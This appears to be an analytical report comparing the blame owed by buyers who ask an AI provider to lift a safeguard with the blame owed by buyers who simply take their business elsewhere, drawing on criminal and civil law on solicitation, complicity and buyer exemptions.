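# Asking an AI Provider to Drop a Safeguard, and Merely Adding to Market Demand: Which Buyer Is More to Blame?

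## What is the difference between asking for an exception and adding to demand?

Companies that develop AI models (providers) use safeguards, which are restrictions, tests or delays imposed to reduce harm. A provider may, for example, block certain kinds of request, forbid certain uses by contract, or hold a new model back for more testing. Safeguards usually burden some customers, who can respond in two ways. Some ask for an exception, meaning that the provider lifts or loosens the safeguard for one customer, a class of customers or everyone. Others ask for nothing and buy what suits them. If enough of them prefer a less restrictive product, the provider loses revenue, which gives it much the same reason to loosen the safeguard as a request would.

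This second kind of pressure, called aggregate demand, consists of many separate purchases, none of them made as a request to the provider. It can also push providers towards caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions reports that users uninstalled ChatGPT after its developer, OpenAI, struck a deal with the Pentagon. The cases that matter here are those where demand pushes providers away from caution.

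Suppose the provider gives in and drops a safeguard it should have kept, and people who had no say are harmed. The provider bears blame because it made the decision. Do its customers share the blame, and does the customer who asked deserve more of it than those who only bought? Buyers do make such requests, sometimes forcefully. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had threatened his company, the AI developer Anthropic, to make it remove two safeguards.

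### Five steps from buying to pressing

There is a range of conduct between asking for an exception and merely buying, and the steps are easier to see in an ordinary business. Imagine a farm-supply wholesaler that sells a strong weedkiller only to farms whose staff have taken a one-day course in spraying it. The law doesn't require the course, but the wholesaler does, because careless spraying lets the weedkiller drift onto neighbours' land. A farm that wants the weedkiller might do any of the following.

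1. Buy. The farm orders from whichever wholesaler is cheapest and never thinks about the course.
2. Buy while knowing the effect. The farm switches to a rival that requires no course. Its manager knows that the first wholesaler is losing orders over the course and may drop it.
3. Complain, or state a preference. The manager tells the sales representative that the course is a nuisance in spring, when everyone is busy.
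4. Ask the seller to lift a specific safeguard or bring a release forward. The manager writes to ask for the weedkiller without the course, or for the new formula before the drift tests are over.
5. Offer money or make a threat to get it. The manager promises to double the order if the wholesaler waives the course, or to close the account if it doesn't.

The second step adds knowledge to the first. At the third, the buyer talks to the seller about the safeguard, and at the fourth it names what it wants the seller to do. The fifth adds another reason to do it, unrelated to whether the course is a good idea. The steps run from less to more direct pressure, but they don't yet rank blame. A large farm at the second step may do more to end the course than a small one at the fourth.

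The AI industry has examples of the later steps. In a successful example of the third step, users told Anthropic that its blanket rule against certain political uses of its Claude models also got in the way of policy research and civic education, and the company loosened the rule. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that blocks on cyber content had made the product nearly unusable. The developer had also looked for the form to request access, so the complaint was already turning into a request.

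The fourth step can be a blunt request or routine paperwork that the provider invites. A customer of Microsoft's cloud service, posting as nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, said that the filters on OpenAI's models were "too strict", that the firm wanted them removed completely, and that Microsoft had refused. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, by contrast, invites security professionals to apply for reduced blocking if the safeguards interrupt their work, and the company aims to reply within seven business days. Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may also tailor its restrictions by contract for selected government customers, for instance to permit foreign intelligence analysis, if it judges the remaining protections adequate. Nobody would think worse of a hospital's security team for filling in a form, so when a request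 is wrong, it must be for some reason other than the mere fact that a customer asked.

### Some words from the criminal law

Courts have spent centuries working out how to divide blame between a person who does wrong and the people around them. Their terms are useful here as a model of shared blame, but using them doesn't mean that any buyer has committed an offence. Asking a provider to drop a voluntary safeguard is not in itself a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation).

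The principal is the person or firm that commits the wrong, and an accessory is one that prompts it or helps with it. Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee*, a leading UK Supreme Court judgment, illustrate the distinction with a bank robbery. The robber who goes in with the shotgun is the principal. The one who keeps guard outside is an accessory, and so is the one who paid for the robbery but was nowhere near the bank. Each accessory "shares the culpability" because each encouraged or assisted the crime. If dropping a safeguard was wrong, the provider is the principal and the buyers are the possible accessories.

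Solicitation means asking, urging or commanding someone to do a specific wrong. The course publisher Lumen Learning quotes the definition in the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. Under it, someone who "commands, encourages or requests" that another person engage in specific conduct amounting to a crime, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating that crime, is guilty of solicitation. The offence is complete as soon as the person asks, even if the other never acts. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part II. Criminal Solicitation*, even a message that never arrives counts, provided that the sender meant it to arrive.

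To induce a wrong is to succeed in getting someone to commit it by giving them a reason, such as a request, a payment or a threat. To aid a wrong is to help the principal who commits it, and an aider need not have suggested it.

These words fit the top of the five-step scale fairly well. A farm manager who asks the wholesaler to waive the course does something like soliciting, if waiving it would be wrong, and something like inducing if the wholesaler agrees because of the letter. The requirement of specific conduct helps explain why grumbling about the course counts for less, because the grumbler hasn't said what the wholesaler should do. The words fit the lower steps less well. If a farm quietly takes its orders elsewhere, the lost orders give the wholesaler a reason to drop the course, but the farm never offered them as one. It isn't obvious whether that is a weak form of inducement or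 something else, and the answer matters a lot.

Culpability, which is how much blame a person deserves, is also distinct from legal liability, which is what a court may impose. The two can differ even in criminal law. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, describes a sports-shop assistant who sells a baseball bat while believing that the customer will probably use it for an assault as well as for baseball. The customer then attacks someone. As the Commission read the case law of the time, the assistant was guilty of the assault, just as the attacker was. The Commission thought this was a mistake, because only the attacker intended the assault, and people who receive the same conviction should be at least comparably culpable. It proposed convicting such a seller of a lesser offence, unless the seller intended the attack.

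By contrast, a buyer who urges a provider to drop a safeguard might deserve a good deal of blame even though no court would take up the case. Whether the buyer has a duty to repair the harm is a separate question, since people sometimes owe compensation for damage that was hardly their fault.

### Derivative fault

An accessory's blame depends on the principal's. Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, writes that accomplice liability is "derivative" in every American jurisdiction, in the sense that courts punish the accomplice for the principal's acts and not for her own acts of helping. If the principal did no wrong, the accomplice has no blame to share. The Law Commission illustrates this with an English case in which one person prepares a syringe of heroin and hands it to another, who injects himself and dies. The first person may have done something else wrong, but he is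 not an accessory to the death, because the second committed no offence by injecting himself.

The moral version of the idea is derivative fault, which exists only because someone else's act is or would be wrong. A buyer can share blame for a dropped safeguard only if the provider was wrong to drop it. If Anthropic's looser rule on political content is better than the old one, the users who complained share no fault for the change, however hard they pushed. The same goes for a firm that silently leaves a provider over a pointless filter. I suspect we call a customer pushy only when we already think the safeguard was a good one. In any case, we have to settle whether it was good before it makes sense to compare askers with buyers.

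The words "or would be" cover requests that fail. In another of the Commission's examples, a lookout keeps watch while a robber with a knife walks towards the victim, but the police arrest the robber before he gets there. Although no robbery takes place, the Commission held that the lookout should still answer for a lesser offence of assisting or encouraging one. A buyer who asks for a dangerous exception and is refused is in a similar position, and may still be at fault for asking even though no harm resulted.

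The limits of derivative fault appeared early in the law. Suppose one man falsely tells another that a householder has agreed to give up some item, and sends him into the house to fetch it. The second man believes the story, so he is not a burglar, and on a strict derivative theory the liar could not be guilty of burglary either. English courts found ways to convict the liar in such cases, and Capps notes that American law has also moved some way from the strict theory. Similarly, a buyer might pose as a hospital to get an AI provider to lift a block. If the provider checked carefully and decided reasonably on what it knew, the buyer is at fault in its own right, not through any fault of the provider's.

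### Four buyers

This example and its figures are invented. A provider's model blocks a class of requests that could seriously harm third parties (people who neither use the model nor agreed to the risk). Dropping the block would be wrong. Four kinds of buyer find the block inconvenient.

| Buyer | Yearly spending | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | Asks the provider to drop the block |
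| B | $6 million | Silently moves to a less restrictive rival |
| C | $3,000 | Asks the provider to drop the block |
| D | 2,000 firms at $3,000 each, $6 million together | Each firm silently moves to a less restrictive rival |

The comparison rests on a few assumptions. All the buyers are honest and know that losing business over the block puts pressure on the provider, so B and the D firms are at the second step of the scale, not the first. A and C make no offers or threats, so they stay at the fourth. The provider can work out from its records why B and the D firms left. The wrong in question is that the provider drops the block, whatever one thinks of the rival.

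The invented block roughly resembles a real one. In July 2026, Anthropic sorted the cyber requests that its safeguards blocked into activities with legitimate defensive uses and activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Customers could not get blocks on the second group adjusted through the ordinary application. The invented block belongs in that group.

A and B have the same money at stake, but only A asks for an exception, so if A is more to blame than B, the reason must be that it asked. C and any single D firm differ in the same way, with $3,000 at stake. A and C make the same request, but A's carries much more weight because A spends 2,000 times as much. B and the D buyers together take away the same $6 million, B through one decision and the D buyers through 2,000.

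C is also useful because it comes closer than A to bare asking. A never mentions leaving, but the provider knows what A is worth and may read a threat into even the politest letter. Hardly anyone would read a threat into a letter from a customer worth $3,000. But C's letter may achieve nothing, and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. According to Hughes and Toulson, English prosecutors who have proved encouragement need not prove that it had any effect, partly because in a crowd of supporters nobody could show that one voice made the difference. Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody can take part in another's wrong without making some difference to it. If he is right and the provider ignores C, then C has no share in the provider's wrong, though it may still have done wrong by asking. The same difficulty applies to a single D firm, which has said nothing to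 the provider and is very unlikely to be pivotal, that is, to be the one customer whose departure changes the provider's mind.

People most naturally compare a different pair, the big customer that pressures the provider (A) and one small firm that gradually leaves (a D firm). These two differ in both what they ask for and how much money is involved, so someone who finds A worse can't tell from the comparison whether they are reacting to the request or to the $6 million.

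Real cases tend to have the same defect, because the customers with the most money often have the best access. Microsoft lets all its cloud customers adjust the sensitivity of the filters on its AI models, but they need special approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply for it, so a firm in C's position might not be able to.

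## When does the law blame a person for asking someone else to do wrong?

Criminal courts can convict a person for asking someone else to commit a crime, even if nobody acts on the request. If the other person commits the crime, the courts can convict the asker of that crime instead. Civil courts mainly award compensation, so they can usually hold the asker responsible only after somebody has done the wrong.

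Suppose a fruit grower asks a haulage firm to send a driver out overnight without the legally required rest period, because the strawberries have to be in the shops by morning. Breaking the rest rule is a crime in this example. The grower won't be driving and can't give the firm orders, so all he has done is ask.

### The request

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which influenced thirty-four American criminal codes, treats commanding, encouraging and requesting equally as forms of solicitation. It therefore makes no difference that the grower asks politely and offers nothing in return.

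The request must be for specific conduct. A grower who only complains that rest rules are ruining the fruit trade is not liable, but one who asks for the rules to be broken on a particular night with a particular lorry can be. A person can also be liable for asking someone to be an accomplice to a crime.

The asker must also have the purpose of bringing the crime about. Under the Code, a person acts purposely if a result is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Our grower would be happy for the driver to rest if the fruit could still arrive by morning. But he wants the driver to skip the rest as the way of getting the fruit there, so skipping it is part of his purpose. Another grower might book the same firm at the ordinary price, knowing that its drivers usually skip the rest but not asking them to.

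Attaching a condition to the request doesn't normally help the asker. A grower who asks the firm to skip the rest break only if the motorway is slow has still made the request. A change of heart helps if the grower, of his own accord, talks the firm out of the trip or stops it in some other way. Backing out because an inspector has started asking questions isn't enough, nor is putting the trip off until a better night.

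Courts don't wait to see whether the firm agrees, partly because the grower has already done everything he meant to do. If two growers send identical letters and one happens to write to a more scrupulous firm, it is hard to see what he did to deserve better treatment. Under a related rule in the Code, the asker is guilty even if the person he asked is insane or immune from prosecution, because, as the American Law Institute notes, such facts are "extraneous to his culpability". Treating the request itself as the crime also lets the police step in before the lorry leaves.

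Some lawyers have doubted whether asking someone to commit a crime should be an offence at all. They argue that the other person has a will of their own and may refuse, and that an asker who leaves the deed to somebody else may be too timid to be much of a danger. The doubt appears in the commentary the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its solicitation statute. The Model Penal Code commentary also considers it, but favours punishment because requests bring criminals together and a person who works through a hireling may be more calculating than the hireling.

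The other person's will matters here because AI providers can refuse a request, and often do. That seems a better reason to blame the provider fully than to excuse the buyer. The firm was free to refuse the grower, but that doesn't change what he was trying to get it to do.

England used to have a similar offence, incitement, which Parliament replaced with three offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under section 44, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. Hughes and Toulson point out that Parliament expressly provided that foresight is not enough for this intention. Section 45 covers people who believe that the crime will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 extends this to people who believe that one or more of several crimes will happen, without knowing which. All three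 offences apply even if nobody commits the crime, and pressure and threats count as encouragement. A person who acted reasonably in the circumstances has a defence.

Section 45 is wider than the American definition because it doesn't require purpose. Suppose the grower never mentions rest and only writes that the fruit must arrive by six, whatever it takes. He believes that the firm can do this only by breaking the rule, and that it will break it. He might persuade an American jury that this wasn't his purpose, but an English prosecutor could rely on his belief that the firm would break the rule.

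### When the other person goes ahead

If the firm agrees and the driver sets off without his rest, the grower becomes liable for the driving offence itself. Two New York statutes cover the request and the completed offence. The New York State Senate's *Criminal solicitation in the fifth degree* applies to a person who "solicits, requests, commands, importunes" or otherwise tries to get another to commit a crime, so it covers the grower's letter as soon as he sends it. The New York State Senate's *Criminal liability for conduct of another* uses nearly the same list of verbs to make the asker liable for the crime once the other person commits it, which here happens when the lorry leaves.

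An accessory's guilt derives from the principal's, so if the driver takes his rest, the grower has no driving offence to share and the prosecutor has to rely on the request itself. The prosecution must prove that the crime took place, but under section 2.06 of the Code, on complicity, it can convict the accomplice even if another jury has acquitted the principal. This seems morally right too, since a buyer who talked a provider into something wrong would be no less to blame even if the provider got away with it.

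The Code requires the same purpose for complicity as for solicitation, but some states require less. Washington State's statute, as published by Code Publishing, makes a person an accomplice if they solicit, encourage or aid a crime knowing that this will promote it. Knowledge without one of those acts is not enough.

In England, the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 covers those who "aid, abet, counsel or procure" a crime. Courts now treat most of this as assistance or encouragement. Counselling is the closest to asking, and prosecutors needn't prove that it had an effect. In *R v Calhaem* (1985), Kathleen Calhaem had hired a man to kill a woman she regarded as a rival. He testified that he had decided not to go through with it, and killed the woman only because she screamed and he lost control. The Court of Appeal still upheld Calhaem's conviction for murder, because the two had been in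 contact and he had committed the crime she asked for.

Procuring a crime requires a causal link but no contact about the crime. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, explained this in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1975)*. The case concerned a person who secretly adds spirits to a friend's drinks, knowing that the friend will soon drive home. The friend then drives with too much alcohol in his blood, which is an offence whether or not he knows how much he has drunk. The person who spiked the drinks never asked him to do anything, but can be guilty of procuring the offence because he set out to bring it about and took the steps to do so.

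A request that the other person ignores can therefore be counselling, but it can't be procuring. The distinction will matter for buyer C.

Hughes and Toulson quote Sir Michael Foster, an eighteenth-century judge, on how far a person who asks for a crime is responsible for what the other person does. If the other person commits a quite different crime, he alone is responsible for it, and the request was only "a fruitless ineffectual temptation". The asker is still responsible if only the time, place or method changes. They also give the example of someone who encourages another person to borrow a stranger's bicycle without permission and bring it back. If the other person keeps it, he is guilty of theft, but the one who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

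This was the central problem in *Jogee*. Ameen Jogee and his friend Hirsi went to a woman's house, where Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed the woman's partner to death. Jogee was outside for much of the quarrel, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part by encouraging Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to do really serious harm.

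The Supreme Court held that the judge had required too little for guilt. Jogee had to intend to encourage or assist what Hirsi did, not just foresee that he might do it. Foresight is only evidence of that intention, though sometimes strong evidence, and this has been the rule since 2016. On the jury's findings, Jogee was guilty of at least manslaughter. The court described its ruling on foresight as correcting a wrong turn that judges had taken in 1984. *The Demise of “Parasitic Accessorial Liability”* (2016), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, disputes that history and argues that the court was reforming the law.

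Intention is also different from desire. In the court's example, someone who supplies a weapon to help a criminal can be an accessory even if he doesn't care whether the criminal ever uses it. Similarly, a buyer who says "I asked for it, but I didn't care whether they did it" wouldn't have much of an excuse.

### Breaking a contract and other civil wrongs

In the classic civil case, *Lumley v Gye* (1853), a customer pressed a seller to wrong someone else so that he could buy her services. The singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, but Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, persuaded her to break the promise and sing for him. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, as well as Wagner, if Gye had done this knowingly.

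Lord Hoffmann set out the modern version of the rule in the House of Lords in *OBG v Allan* (2007). One party must break a contract, and the person who persuaded them must know that the act will be a breach and intend that breach, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Gye would no doubt have preferred to hire Wagner without any breach, but someone in his position is still liable. A person isn't liable if the breach is only a foreseeable side effect of what they did. There must also be a sufficient causal connection between the persuasion and the breach, so a failed request matters less in civil law than in criminal law.

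Knowledge here means what the person actually knew. In one of the three appeals, a financier had backed two employees who were diverting a property deal from their employer. He had asked them about a conflict of interest and believed their false assurance that there was none, so he wasn't liable. His position would have been worse if he had suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out.

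The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to other civil wrongs in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024). A clothing company had infringed the trade marks of Beverly Hills Polo Club by selling goods under the name Santa Monica Polo Club. The company was liable whether or not it knew it was infringing, and the claimants wanted to hold two of its directors jointly liable. Lord Leggatt held that someone who procures or assists another's civil wrong is jointly liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful, even when whoever commits the wrong is liable without knowing them.

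English criminal courts had reached much the same conclusion long before. Hughes and Toulson describe *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Magistrates found two of the solicitors who handled the sale guilty of aiding him, but a higher court quashed the convictions because they did not know about the extra £250.

An accessory needs to know more than the principal because the principal does the act and is usually better placed to check it. Also, the accessory's fault lies in joining in a wrong, which is difficult to do without knowing the facts that make it wrong.

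### Blaming suppliers for their customers

Other cases concern persuasion aimed at nobody in particular. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued Amstrad over a double-deck tape recorder. Its advertisements boasted that buyers could copy their favourite cassettes, which would often infringe copyright. The House of Lords held that Amstrad wasn't liable. Lord Templeman reasoned that the defendant must generally persuade an individual infringer and bring about a particular infringement. Amstrad had persuaded people to buy a machine, but each buyer then decided whether to copy a cassette, which one, and whether to ask permission.

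If Amstrad had been liable, it would have been held responsible for thousands of decisions by people it never met, some of whom only recorded their own piano playing. Persuasion is linked to something a person did when there is a named wrongdoer and a particular wrong.

The US Supreme Court took up a related problem in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet access to millions of homes, and some of its subscribers downloaded music illegally. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 cases of illegal downloading linked to its subscribers' internet addresses. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies complained that it kept serving customers it knew were repeat offenders. A jury awarded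 them $1 billion.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision against Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a supplier is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the majority allowed two ways of proving this intent. The supplier may have induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing company Grokster had by marketing its software to users of Napster, a program that people mostly used to swap copyrighted music. Or it may have provided a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. It knew that some subscribers were infringing, but it never encouraged them to, and people use internet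 access for many lawful purposes.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it hadn't intended to aid the infringement. But she thought the majority had closed off other kinds of liability without a good reason. In her view, the Court's earlier cases had left room for ordinary doctrines such as aiding and abetting, under which a person can be liable for intentionally helping with a wrong they didn't prompt.

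She also objected to the ruling's effect on a compromise Congress reached in 1998, which protected internet companies from copyright claims if, among other things, they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. If they now face no realistic prospect of liability, she argued, they have little reason to keep such a policy. The majority answered, according to the summary published with the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, that the 1998 law only created defences and never imposed liability on those who serve known infringers.

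*Amstrad* and *Cox* are about suppliers blamed for what their customers did. This report is about whether customers share the blame for what a supplier does, so only some of the reasoning in those cases applies here.

The law still requires an identifiable wrongdoer, but that requirement now counts against the buyer who asks. Amstrad escaped liability because it spoke to the whole market about a machine with innocent uses. A customer who asks a provider to drop a safeguard is addressing the one company that can drop it, about one particular decision, so the customer can't rely on the same argument.

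Inducement also applies easily, because asking the provider to drop the block actively encourages it to do so. Tailoring is harder to apply, because a customer supplies money, which the provider can spend on anything, including better safeguards. Ordinary payment looks much more like internet access than like a tool made for infringement. A fee conditional on dropping the block is different, because its only use is to get the block removed.

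Some of the reasons for protecting Cox don't apply to a customer who asks an AI provider to drop a safeguard. An internet company facing liability might have to police millions of subscribers and cut off a household because a teenager downloaded some songs, while a customer can avoid soliciting a wrong by not asking for it. Blaming customers could also do harm, because providers learn from complaints, and customers who feared blame for every request might stop reporting badly designed safeguards. That is a good reason to be gentle with people who ask in good faith, but it hardly excuses someone who knows that the safeguard protects other people and asks anyway.

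### Buyers A and C

Buyers A ($6 million a year) and C ($3,000) both asked the provider to drop the block. To see how the legal elements apply, we will suppose that a statute required the block and made dropping it a crime. We will also set aside the exemption some codes give to people whose role is a necessary part of the crime, such as the buyer in an illegal sale.

On that supposition, both have done enough to be guilty of solicitation if they know what the block is for. Each wrote to the company that controls the block and asked for a specific act. Each presumably wants convenience and doesn't want anyone harmed, but they hope to get that convenience by having the block removed, so its removal is part of their purpose. The amount they spend doesn't matter, so C is as guilty as A as soon as it sends the letter, and both remain guilty if the provider refuses.

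Blame depends heavily on what the person asking knows. Suppose A knows only that the model keeps refusing its requests, and thinks the block is a clumsy filter that protects nobody. A is then like the solicitors in *Johnson v Youden*, who didn't know the fact that made the sale illegal. A has much less of an excuse if it strongly suspects what the block is for and deliberately avoids asking. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false.

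If the provider gives in, A and C may both have counselled the crime, because nobody has to prove that either letter made a difference. If the law required a causal link, as it does for procuring and for inducing a breach of contract, a court could treat their identical letters differently because of what each one achieved. A's letter could well be the reason the provider dropped the block. C's probably wasn't, and C might escape liability altogether if the provider filed its letter unread and dropped the block for A's sake.

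A can also be liable if dropping the block leads to a third party's injury. Under section 2.06 of the Code, an accomplice in the conduct is liable for a harmful result if he has the state of mind that the crime requires for that result. If recklessness is enough to convict the provider of causing the injury, it is enough for A too. A doesn't need to have wanted anyone hurt, but it must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that someone would be.

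The scope of the request also limits the blame. If A asks the provider to drop the block and the provider also abandons an unrelated test, the provider alone is responsible for abandoning the test, as Foster would have held. The provider would likewise be solely responsible for dropping the block if it had decided to do so before either letter arrived. Encouraging someone to do what they have already decided to do may still count if it strengthens their resolve, but a letter that nobody had opened by the time of the decision can hardly have done that.

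### How severely the law treats the asker

Legal systems agree on how to treat a person whose request to do wrong succeeds, but they disagree when the request fails. Most American states now have a general solicitation statute. Before the Model Penal Code, according to the treatise chapter *§ 28.01 General Principles*, most had a general offence that judges had developed, and their statutes covered only the soliciting of particular crimes, such as murder.

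| Law | The other person refuses or ignores the request | The other person commits the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Older common law | A misdemeanour, however serious the crime requested | Guilty of the crime itself |
| Model Penal Code | Same grade as the crime requested, or second degree if that crime is a first-degree felony | Guilty of the crime itself |
| New York, basic offence | A violation, which ranks below a crime | Guilty of the crime itself |
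| England, 2007 Act | A separate offence, generally with the same maximum sentence as the crime | Guilty of the crime itself |

Someone who successfully asks another person to commit a crime is guilty of the same offence as the person who commits it. The law doesn't assume that asking is a lesser way of taking part. Judges can still distinguish between the two people when sentencing them, and someone who masterminded a robbery may well get a longer term than the nervous accomplice who carried it out.

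The law varies widely in how it treats failed requests. Under the Code, someone whose request is refused is nearly as guilty as someone whose request succeeds, while under New York's basic offence he has barely broken the law. The Code's approach fits the idea that people deserve blame for what they try to bring about, and New York's is easier to defend if blame depends on the harm they cause. Neither approach is the law's settled view of how much blame a failed request deserves.

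C might get some relief even under the Code. Section 5.05 allows a court to reduce the grade of a solicitation, or in extreme cases to dismiss the prosecution, if the conduct was very unlikely to lead to a crime and neither the conduct nor the person poses enough danger to the public. A letter from a $3,000 customer asking a large company to change a model for everyone might qualify. The buyer's size can therefore matter legally because it affects how dangerous the request was, though it doesn't change what C asked for or why.

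All these grades compare an asker with a principal, not with a customer who silently takes its business elsewhere, so how A compares with the provider is little guide to how A compares with B.

### When the thing asked for is lawful

The examples so far have involved a crime, a breach of contract or another legal wrong. Now suppose the haulage firm gives its drivers an extra hour's rest that no law requires. If the grower asks the firm to skip that hour, he commits no offence, even if a tired driver later causes a crash, because the firm is free to skip it. Asking a provider to drop a voluntary safeguard isn't solicitation for the same reason.

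In *Allen v Flood* (1898), the House of Lords held by a majority that it is not a civil wrong to persuade someone to do what they are legally entitled to do, even out of malice. Flood and Taylor were shipwrights working by the day at a London shipyard. The yard's ironworkers objected to them because they had done ironwork elsewhere, and Allen, an official of the boilermakers' union, told the employer that the ironworkers would walk out unless it let the two men go. The employer dismissed them, which it could do without breaking any contract. They sued Allen and lost.

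That decision settles what a court may do about such pressure, but not whether Allen treated Flood and Taylor decently, and many people would think he didn't. The same goes for A's letter about a voluntary safeguard. The legal position would change if the provider had promised another customer by contract to keep the safeguard. Someone who knew of the promise and pressed the provider to break it might then be in Gye's position, but the liability would come from the broken promise, not the safeguard.

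If we use the elements as a guide to moral blame, knowledge is harder to establish than it is in court. A published criminal statute forbids skipping the legal rest period, and people can't normally plead that they hadn't read it. A customer has no such text to consult about whether a particular block is vital or overcautious. The provider has the test results and the reports of misuse, while the customer may have only an error message. A first letter asking the provider to remove the block may therefore be innocent. But if the provider replies by explaining whom the block protects and how they could be hurt without it, and the customer has no reason to doubt the explanation, a customer that sends the same letter again can no longer say it didn't know.

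## Why does the law usually spare a buyer who only buys?

A drug buyer is more essential to the crime than many accessories are, because a dealer can't make a sale without a buyer, while a gang can rob a bank without a lookout. Courts still seldom treat the buyer as an accessory to the sale. He may have committed a lesser offence of his own, or none.

### Two grams of cocaine

A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009). Salman Abuelhawa bought cocaine for his own use from a dealer called Mohammed Said, whose mobile phone the FBI was tapping. On 5 July 2003, Abuelhawa rang Said and asked for a gram. Said rang back, and they chose a meeting place. In a third call, Abuelhawa said there were other people around, so they chose somewhere else. A week later he rang to ask for half a gram, then rang again to make it a whole one. Said told him to come to a butcher's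 shop, but later called back, and they agreed to meet at the restaurant next door instead.

Said's two sales were felonies. Abuelhawa's two purchases were only misdemeanours, with a combined maximum of two years in prison. But a separate provision makes it a felony to use a phone "in causing or facilitating" a drug felony, and each call is a separate offence. Prosecutors therefore charged Abuelhawa with six felonies, one for each call, including those Said had made. A jury convicted him on all six. He faced up to 24 years in prison but got two years' probation and a $2,000 fine, while Said got 87 months in prison.

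The trial judge accepted the charge. He said that if he phoned the clothing company L.L. Bean and ordered a shirt, he would have caused the company to ship it to him. The court of appeals upheld the convictions because the phone had undoubtedly made Said's sales easier.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Souter reasoned that in ordinary English the word "sale" already implies a buyer, so saying that the buyer facilitates the sale adds nothing, just as nobody would say that a borrower facilitates a bank loan. He also considered how the penalties had changed. Until 1970, buying narcotics was a felony, as selling them was, and using a phone for a drug offence added at least two years. In 1970 Congress reduced simple possession to a misdemeanour, and in the same Act it limited the phone provision to people who facilitate a felony. Souter thought Congress was unlikely to have made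 small purchases a minor offence and then turned them back into felonies whenever the buyer used a phone.

The government's best argument was that the buyer's phone call went beyond what a drug sale requires. In *Brief for the United States*, Kneedler, Glavin and colleagues acknowledged that courts don't treat someone as an accessory to a drug sale merely for receiving the drugs, because every sale involves a recipient. But they argued that not every sale involves a phone call, and that phones help both sides avoid the police. According to SCOTUSblog's *Oral Argument Recap*, Chief Justice Roberts asked about two people trying to buy drugs in a park, one by waving to the dealer and the other by phoning. The government's lawyer said the one with the phone would face up to four more years. The Court doubted that Congress had wanted that result.

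Abuelhawa phoned a dealer and asked for a specific amount of an illegal drug, which sounds a lot like solicitation. But he asked only for the sale, and a buyer has to let the seller know what he wants. The law's leniency towards buyers would mean very little if it didn't cover placing an order. It is less clear that this leniency should cover a customer who asks the seller to commit some further wrong.

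### Going along and taking the lead

Justice Souter relied partly on an older U.S. Supreme Court case, *Gebardi et al. v. United States* (1932). A man and a woman who weren't yet married had travelled between states to sleep together. The Mann Act of 1910 made it a crime to transport a woman across state lines for an "immoral purpose", or to help someone do so. The man had bought the train tickets for at least one journey, and the woman had agreed beforehand to go. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to break the Act.

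The Court held that the woman hadn't helped to transport herself merely by agreeing to go. Congress knew that many women would travel willingly but set no penalty for them, so it can't have meant them to be covered by the general words about people who "aid or assist". Justice Stone compared her to a person who buys liquor from an illegal seller, because courts had refused to treat such buyers as abettors of the sale. She wasn't guilty of conspiracy either, since a conviction would have punished her under one statute for consent that Congress had left unpunished in another. The man had conspired with nobody else, so the Court reversed both convictions.

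The U.S. Supreme Court had already suggested a limit to this protection in *United States v. Holte* (1915). It imagined a woman who suggests the journey herself, hoping to blackmail the man, and buys the railway tickets, and it saw no reason why she shouldn't be guilty. In *Gebardi*, by contrast, nothing showed that the woman was the "active or moving spirit" behind the trips. Someone whose participation the crime requires can therefore still become an accessory by taking the lead. Abuelhawa took the lead in a sense, since he made the first call on both nights. But he did only what customers do, whereas the woman imagined in *Holte* took over the transporter's job.

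The Model Penal Code contains a general version of the exemption. Under section 2.06(6)(b), a person is not an accomplice if the offence "is so defined that his conduct is inevitably incident to its commission", unless the law provides otherwise. Pennsylvania has enacted the same words, and they also appear in the *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023).

Whether the buyer is exempt depends largely on how the statute defines the offence. If it forbids shops to sell fireworks without a licence, the customer's purchase is an inevitable part of the offence. But if it forbids shops to store fireworks without a licence, a shop can commit the offence without any customer, so a customer who persuades a shopkeeper to keep forty boxes in the cellar for him can't rely on the exemption.

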